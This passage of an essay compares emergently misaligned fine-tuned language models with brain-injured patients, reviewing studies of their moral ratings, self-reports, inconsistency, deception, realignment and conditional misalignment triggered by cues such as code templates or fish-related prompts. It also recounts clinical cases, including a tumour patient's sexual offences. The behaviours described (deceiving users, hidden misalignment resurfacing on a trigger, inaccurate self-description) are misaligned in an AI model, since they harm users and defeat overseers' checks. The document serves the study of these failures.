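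A fine-tuned model's moral opinions depend on its training data. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave a moral questionnaire to versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. On a scale from −0.5 (full agreement with the original model's leanings) to 0.5 (the opposite), the original models averaged −0.17. Those trained on wrong trivia answers moved towards the opposite view, averaging 0.09. Those trained on insecure code gave less consistent results but leaned further in the original direction on average, at −0.29.

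*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* similarly reports that most models trained on insecure code still rate care and fairness highly, while ordinary models told to play a toxic character do not. The insecure-code models could therefore resemble the patients as Roskies describes them, who hold the right moral beliefs but aren't moved by them. But these models also rate most other moral concerns highly, so they may just have become more likely to agree with any statement they are shown.

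### Acting against what it knows

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) suggest that a gap between what a model knows and what it says can itself cause misalignment. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The trained models repeated the kind of error they had learned, but they still gave the true answer a higher probability when they had to choose between a true and a false one.

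Models fine-tuned on the mildest errors in mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time. The most blatant errors raised this to over 60%, with little loss of general ability.

The team then changed one fact at a time, for 12 facts about recent events and similar subjects, and measured how strongly the model still represented the true version. Models that represented it more strongly were more misaligned (r = 0.96, leaving out one exception). The team also trained models on text that described a whole world in which the false fact was true. These models accepted the falsehood more fully, and in 11 of the 12 cases they were less misaligned than models simply trained to assert it.

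The models that had lost the true fact were the least hostile, the opposite of what we would expect if hostility came from losing knowledge. In this respect a misaligned model resembles EVR, who knew what to do but did something else. The parallel is loose because the experiments concern facts rather than morals, and EVR's knowledge did not cause his trouble.

### Are hostile models too inconsistent to have values?

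A hostile model often gives a perfectly decent answer. When Haseeb and Tahir put 168 questions to their three copies, eight times each, only 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 350 questions. For 65% of the questions, the insecure-code version gave at least one clearly harmful answer. That sounds like a thoroughly hostile model, but a 10% chance of harm on each attempt would be enough to produce it:

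1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A tendency this erratic can still be a value, because a change in what an agent favours can last and follow a pattern without deciding every choice. A man who starts insulting his wife in one conversation out of three has changed for the worse, even if the other two are pleasant. Lockwood's patients were inconsistent too, and agreed to work for a stranger some of the time.

The objection is harder to answer if the hostile answers are only noise. Noise can look like new values when there are only two options, as in the game of keeping or sharing money. But an open question has many possible answers, and most random departures from the usual one would be odd or irrelevant rather than malicious.

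The control models are also evidence against noise as the explanation. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers had models play 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times over. The researchers measured stability as

R = 1 ÷ average spread of the repeated ratings.

Training on insecure code reduced R by 75% on average, and training on secure code reduced it by 60%. Most of the instability therefore occurred with either kind of code, but the models trained on secure code stayed much better aligned.

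When repeated ratings varied, those from a secure-code model usually differed by a single point, while those from an insecure-code model were more likely to jump from one opinion to another. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings for the same character and statement were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two cases after secure code and none before fine-tuning. GPT-4o's ratings also became more extreme after fine-tuning. The share that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 48% with secure code and 73% with insecure code.

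Patients with ventromedial damage also contradict themselves about which foods and colours they prefer, so if inconsistency ruled out having values, it would rule out theirs too. However, the patients contradicted themselves about their own tastes, whereas the models did so when speaking for invented characters. A better comparison would be to give a hostile model the patients' test and check whether its preferences among three things form a consistent order.

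### Insight

Patients such as JS, who blamed the people he attacked, often fail to notice that they have changed.

Vaugrante and colleagues found something different in their GPT-4.1 models. They asked each model whether it was, for example, good or evil, harmless or harmful, trusted or feared. The model answered in four ways: by choosing a label, giving a number, rating its agreement on a scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. The last method is indirect, so a model can't rely on a stock phrase about itself.

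On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original models rated themselves at 0.04 on average and the misaligned ones at 0.53. After further training on correct examples, the misaligned models' average fell to 0.19. Across 15 models, those that gave more harmful answers tended to rate themselves as more misaligned (rank correlation 0.79). The intentions that the models stated in imaginary situations correlated even more strongly with the harmfulness of their answers (0.90).

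These models may know something about themselves that JS did not, or they may describe themselves as harmful only because they have learned to write as a villain. An actor playing Iago will call himself a villain if the script requires it, but that is no evidence that he knows his own character. Wang and colleagues found that misaligned reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the working they write out before answering. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining themselves.

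Weckauff and colleagues provide the best test of this objection. Each of their six versions was given pairs of descriptions, one of a decent AI system and one of a harmful one, and had to choose which it more closely resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of cases. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the decent one every time. Yet the legal and security versions were among the most harmful of the six, giving at least one clearly harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed much the same split.

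Neither theory fits all six versions. The legal and security versions behaved like villains but described themselves as decent. A model following a villain's script should also describe itself as a villain, and a model with real self-knowledge should have recognised how harmful it was. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the activation patterns linked to harmful behaviour and to harmful self-description were almost independent. Training could therefore change how a model behaves without much changing how it describes itself.

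The three versions that chose the decent system still rated themselves less favorably than the original model rated itself, scoring between 0.28 and 0.41 compared with 0.04 (higher is worse). Vaugrante's insecure-code models averaged 0.36, so the two studies agree more closely than the choice between descriptions suggests.

The insecure-code model is therefore somewhat like a patient with poor insight, but the reason may be different. Developers train chat models to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, whereas nobody trained JS to say that he was blameless. Fine-tuning on code contains little that would change the model's description of itself.

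### How far the change spreads

Frontal damage tends to affect a patient's work, money and relationships together, and apathy and poor planning are more common than hostility. EMERGE doesn't measure apathy, so it can't show whether models have this symptom. It does show that the spread of bad behaviour varies greatly between models.

Ministral shifted by at least 0.43 in seven of the eight behaviours and by 0.176 in the other, help with weapons. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 in deception and by no more than 0.066 in any other behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but in 68% of these pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. In their models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but did increase discrimination.

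Deception shifted most in nine of the 13 data sets. Models already scored badly on it before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, and the formula magnifies changes when little room is left for them. Schreiber and Goldstein also found the largest effect on deception when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on their broader test of alignment.

Hostile models do not closely resemble the patients. Deceit is not prominent in the usual adult syndrome, and most of the patients' aggression is reactive, whereas a hostile model may mislead a user who has asked a polite question.

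### A comparison with unpleasant but uninjured people

A hostile model may have more in common with a person who has an unpleasant personality and no known brain injury than with the patients. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Psychologists use "Dark Triad" to mean narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Many people have these traits mildly. The researchers recruited 318 volunteers online, not from prisons or clinics, and gave them questionnaires, moral dilemmas and chances to gain money by lying.

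Volunteers with darker personalities reported less sympathy for other people and more pleasure in their suffering, but no less ability to understand what others felt. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, using as few as 36 training items, to answer personality questionnaires as an extremely dark person would. The models showed a similar pattern on different questionnaires. Models trained to be Machiavellian scored much lower on aversion to enjoying others' suffering (2.39 out of 5, down from 4.64), while their score for understanding feelings stayed at about 3.6. JS, by contrast, could not say what an angry or embarrassed character would feel.

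The models differ more clearly from the patients in their responses to the dilemmas. In some dilemmas, harming one person produced a greater good. Models trained on all three traits approved of the harm in 72% of these cases, up from 50% before training. In others, the harm was wrong by any ordinary standard, and approval still rose from 22% to 44%. Koenigs's patients were unusually willing to approve of harm only when it would save others, whereas these models also became more willing to approve of harm without a good cause.

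Training on reversed questionnaire answers made the models less dark, lowering their average score from 2.73 to 1.89. The direction of the change depended on the content of the examples, as we would expect if the models were learning a character.

The human and model profiles match less well in detail. Every dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissists or psychopaths. Among the volunteers, the other tests did not predict narcissism in people whose scores the researchers had held back. The training was also much more direct than training on insecure code, because the examples described a callous person's attitudes. The models may have partly learned how such a person fills in a questionnaire. Lulla and colleagues also report that the models became worse at following instructions, so even this comparison with uninjured people involves models that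 lost some ability.

A hostile model's deceit and malice probably resemble the behavior of unpleasant but uninjured people more than that of patients. The model is more like the patients in its erratic answers and, with some training data, in its mistaken view of itself. Neither resemblance can show whether a network is damaged, since injured and uninjured people can behave in much the same way.

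| | Patients with frontal damage | Hostile fine-tuned models | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Often intact | Mostly intact, though coherence often falls | Close |
| Moral knowledge | Usually intact if injured as adults | Can tell harmful answers from harmless ones; stated opinions depend on the training data | Fairly close |
| Consistency | Contradict their own preferences | Give both decent and hostile answers to the same question | Fairly close |
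| Insight | Often poor | Good or poor, depending on the training data | Mixed |
| Breadth of the change | Work, money and relationships; more apathy than hostility | Several kinds of harmful answer, especially deception | Poor |

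## What does recovery show?

Doctors and AI developers have both undone changes of this kind, sometimes very quickly. But recovery is weaker evidence about the nature of the change than it may seem. A man may behave well again after an operation even if his real values had not been there all along, and a few corrections may make a hostile model polite even if something in it had broken.

### A tumour that grew back

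In 2000 a schoolteacher in Virginia, aged about 40, began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, where he looked mainly for images of children and adolescents. As far as he could remember, he had not had abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. When he made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a rehabilitation programme for sexual addiction because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

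The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. He was thinking of suicide, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the nurses. He had trouble with his balance and seemed unconcerned when he urinated on himself. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, part of the region damaged in JS, the violent engineer.

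After surgeons removed the tumour, the man's urges faded and his balance returned. He completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later he had headaches again and was secretly collecting pornography. The tumour had partly grown back. Surgeons operated a second time, and the urges subsided.

His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003. Later accounts differ on how it ended in court. In *From Neuroscience to Law*, Pernu and Elzein (2020) write that the neurological evidence led to an acquittal, although they also mention the conviction. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, the judge let him complete the programme.

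### What the pattern proves

Pernu and Elzein call one event a *difference-maker* for another if the second would not have happened without the first. A tumour and a crime can coincide by chance, so finding a tumour in an offender doesn't show that it was a difference-maker for the crime. In the Virginia case, however, the behaviour stopped when the tumour was removed, returned when it regrew, and stopped again after the second operation.

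The man's arrest and trial, or the treatment programme he completed, might also explain his first improvement. So might medroxyprogesterone, a hormone that doctors sometimes prescribe to reduce sex drive, which *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists among his drugs. But none of these explains why he relapsed as the tumour regrew and recovered after a second operation. Although he is only one patient, the evidence about cause is better than it is for Gage or EVR, whose doctors could make only one before-and-after comparison.

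The pattern does not show whether the man already had the desires he acted on or the tumour caused them. Suppose he acts on an urge whenever it is stronger than his restraint, with both scored on an invented scale. He may always have had an urge of 4, and the tumour lowered his restraint from 6 to 2. Or his restraint may have stayed at 6 while the tumour raised his urge from 0 to 8. In both cases he offends with the tumour and doesn't offend without it, so the two can't be distinguished by how often the tumour grows back.

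Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have released urges the man already had, but that nobody knew. Swerdlow and others also thought the attraction might always have been present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many researchers taking a different view of pedophilia*. The man's other behaviour fits this explanation, since propositioning nurses while awaiting sentence shows a very general loss of restraint. Scarpazza and colleagues collected 19 cases in which sexual behaviour towards children began with a neurological disorder, and at least ten of those patients were similarly disinhibited, impulsive or hypersexual.

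The main evidence for a new desire is the man's own statement that he had no earlier interest in children, and a man facing prison has an obvious reason to say that. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* raises a third possibility, that some patients abuse children after a brain injury without having sexual fantasies about them. This is hard to believe of a man who spent months collecting images. He also hid his second collection, so by then he had enough restraint to avoid getting caught.

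The case is weaker evidence of new values than Lockwood's experiment, in which patients put in less effort for a stranger than for themselves. Swerdlow said the man knew he was doing wrong. The man also reported trying to hold back, but told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. That could describe someone whose values had not changed but who could no longer act on them.

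His recovery doesn't show whether the tumour gave him a new desire or weakened his restraint either, because removing it would have reversed both effects. Pernu and Elzein consider the view that the tumour was part of him while he had it, so "the tumour did it" and "he wanted it" can both be true. They reply that in practice people treat a tumour as alien to the person and blame it instead of him. That may be a good reason not to punish him, but it isn't evidence about what he wanted.

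### Recovery without healing

The Virginia patient could recover because much of the tissue under his tumour had survived. CBS News explains that a tumour can squeeze so much blood out of the frontal lobe that the area more or less goes to sleep, with effects like those of heavy drinking. EVR also had a tumour, but he lost the tissue under it in the operation, and he was no better eight years later.

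Conduct can sometimes improve even when the brain tissue is gone. The Soviet neuropsychologist Aleksandr Luria developed a method for improving the conduct of soldiers wounded in the Second World War. He had noticed that children did much better at a simple task, such as pressing a button for one coloured light and not for another, when words accompanied it. At first the experimenter said "press" or "not press", then the child said the words aloud, and finally the child only thought them. Luria's patients similarly began in a highly structured setting, where they followed outside cues, and gradually learned to instruct themselves.

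Macmillan, writing for the University of Akron, finds the same elements in less formal recoveries. The woman who followed a written list of daily tasks started doing so ten years after her injury, far too late for ordinary healing to be a likely explanation for her recovery. He thinks the fixed daily routine of driving a coach in Chile helped Gage in a similar way.

A strict routine might help by strengthening a patient's control over her own behaviour, as Luria intended, or by leaving her with fewer decisions to get wrong. Either could work without her regaining any concern for other people that she had lost. The woman with the list still had an impaired memory, so her recovery shows that conduct can improve while the damage remains.

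### How little data repairs a model

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the version of GPT-4o that had become hostile after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it further on secure code, four examples at a time. OpenAI's summary reports that misalignment fell to 0% after 30 of these updates, or 120 examples, which is 2% of the number that had made the model hostile. The paper itself gives 0.1% after 35 updates, because of a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%, even though the model had become hostile through training on code.

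The 120 examples of secure code contain no advice about marriage and no opinions on the Nazis, so they can't have taught the model from scratch how to answer such questions decently. The model must have kept that ability while it was hostile, which is good evidence against gross damage.

The evidence doesn't rule out every kind of damage, because an ability can be blocked without being destroyed. The patient in Virginia had a brain disorder, and he also recovered without being taught anything, once surgeons removed the cause.

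Quick repair also doesn't show that the model's values had stayed the same. People can lose new values as well as old ones. Someone who joins a cult and leaves it after a month at home with her family still shared its aims for a while. A hostile model's weights also stay the same until somebody changes them, so its tendency to give harmful answers could have lasted indefinitely if the researchers hadn't chosen to end it.

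The mathematics of low-rank adaptation makes the same point. An engineer can always get the original weights W back by subtracting the trained product:

W = W′ − s·BA.

Subtracting the added matrices restores the original model exactly, whether fine-tuning had disrupted an ability, taught the model to be cruel, or done both. In this respect a fine-tuned network is more like the man with the tumour than like Gage, because its original weights are intact. But since any change made this way is reversible, we can't infer from its reversibility what kind of change it was.

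### Is the repair real?

When Wang and colleagues tested the repaired GPT-4o for a wider range of bad behaviour, all of it had declined, but some had not returned to its original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the hostility, while training on the same subject does more to reverse its source. The self-ratings of Vaugrante's retrained models also improved but did not quite return to normal.

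Other researchers doubt that repair is generally so quick. *An Emergent Mirage* took models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once its researchers controlled for response length. A model can therefore look reformed partly because it has picked up a superficial feature of the corrective data. This is a reason not to treat OpenAI's 120 examples as a general measure of how shallow the change is, though it does not show that OpenAI's result was an artefact.

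Realigning a model can also make it less useful. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers made models unsafe with one fine-tuning method and tried to correct them with another. One Llama 3.1 model's average usefulness score fell from 77.52 to 55.78 when they realigned it with low-rank adaptation, apparently because it became worse at following instructions. Gemma 2 remained useful, but most methods did little to make it safe again. The Llama result complicates the view that misalignment is a form of damage, because the model lost more ability during realignment.

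Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the harmful training early. This avoids these problems, but because it prevents hostility, it can't show how hostility is undone.

### Hostility that returns in context

A model that passes the usual tests after repair may still turn hostile when a question resembles its old training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked the usual eight questions both in the ordinary way and with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python code template.

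After training on 10,000 good examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding template the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, or roughly one answer in 240. The original GPT-4o gave none. The retraining did not remove all of the hostility, but it removed nearly all of it, even in the setting most likely to bring it out.

Good examples work much less well when developers mix them in with the bad ones, because mixing seems to teach the model when to be hostile. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o looked aligned on the ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of those with the coding template. At 90% insecure code, it still gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions, but to 25.0% of those with the template.

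Dubiński and colleagues showed this more vividly by training GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave normal answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip. When prompts didn't mention the sea, it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so the training had not caused a general loss of ability.

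One result from Dubiński and colleagues affects the original argument about causes. The control model that learned to write insecure code for a class had seemed harmless. But when they trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and worded the questions like a teacher's request, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, and a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. A benign reason for the insecure code may therefore confine the hostility to certain contexts without always preventing it.

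### Suppressed, or never general?

Qureshi (2026), summarising the interview with Evans, concludes that common repairs may conceal misalignment without removing it. Hostility that returns with a cue suggests this, but there are two other explanations.

The first is that the hostility was tied to the cue from the start. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes three models that Rohan Saxena trained entirely on bad medical advice. Every training question asked for the answer inside a particular pair of tags. Afterwards, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time when a question included this instruction, and no more than 1.0% of the time when it did not. The models had no later corrective training that could have suppressed the hostility.

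A phrase similar to the cue could also trigger misalignment. One model had learned to begin its bad advice with "it looks like a duck", and it was misaligned in 17.5% of cases when a question asked for those words. When a question asked for "it quacks like a duck" instead, the rate was 23.8%. Misalignment depended less on the cue in models trained on bad financial advice, which gave misaligned answers in 6.25–16.25% of cases without it. Saxena thinks this is because ideas such as risk and investment come up in many other subjects.

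The second explanation is that the repair worked equally well everywhere, but there was more hostility to remove in one place. Imagine a model that gives misaligned answers to 5% of ordinary questions and 50% of coding-style ones. If retraining cuts both rates to a fiftieth, they become

5% ÷ 50 = 0.1% and 50% ÷ 50 = 1%.

The second rate is still ten times the first, although nothing is being suppressed in either setting. The insecure-code models were already more hostile in code-like formats before anyone tried to repair them, so the format could explain at least part of Dubiński's result.

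Researchers could separate these explanations by looking inside the repaired model. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero. If the feature stayed unusually active after retraining, that would suggest suppression. Researchers could also repeat the harmful training and see whether the repaired model turned hostile faster than it did the first time.

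The schoolteacher's tumour had grown back when he relapsed, so his brain had changed again, whereas a coding template can make a model relapse without changing its weights. His relapse is evidence that the tumour caused his behaviour, and it gives no reason to think that the first operation had only hidden the problem.

Patients with lasting damage are a closer match. *The Pathogenesis of Disinhibition in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury* describes two people whose intellectual abilities improved after their injuries but who still had trouble controlling their impulses. The trouble depended on their surroundings and was the biggest obstacle to their return to ordinary social life. Such problems typically appear only after discharge. A patient can seem recovered on the ward because very little there tests his self-control, just as a model can seem repaired when nobody asks it a question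 that looks like code.
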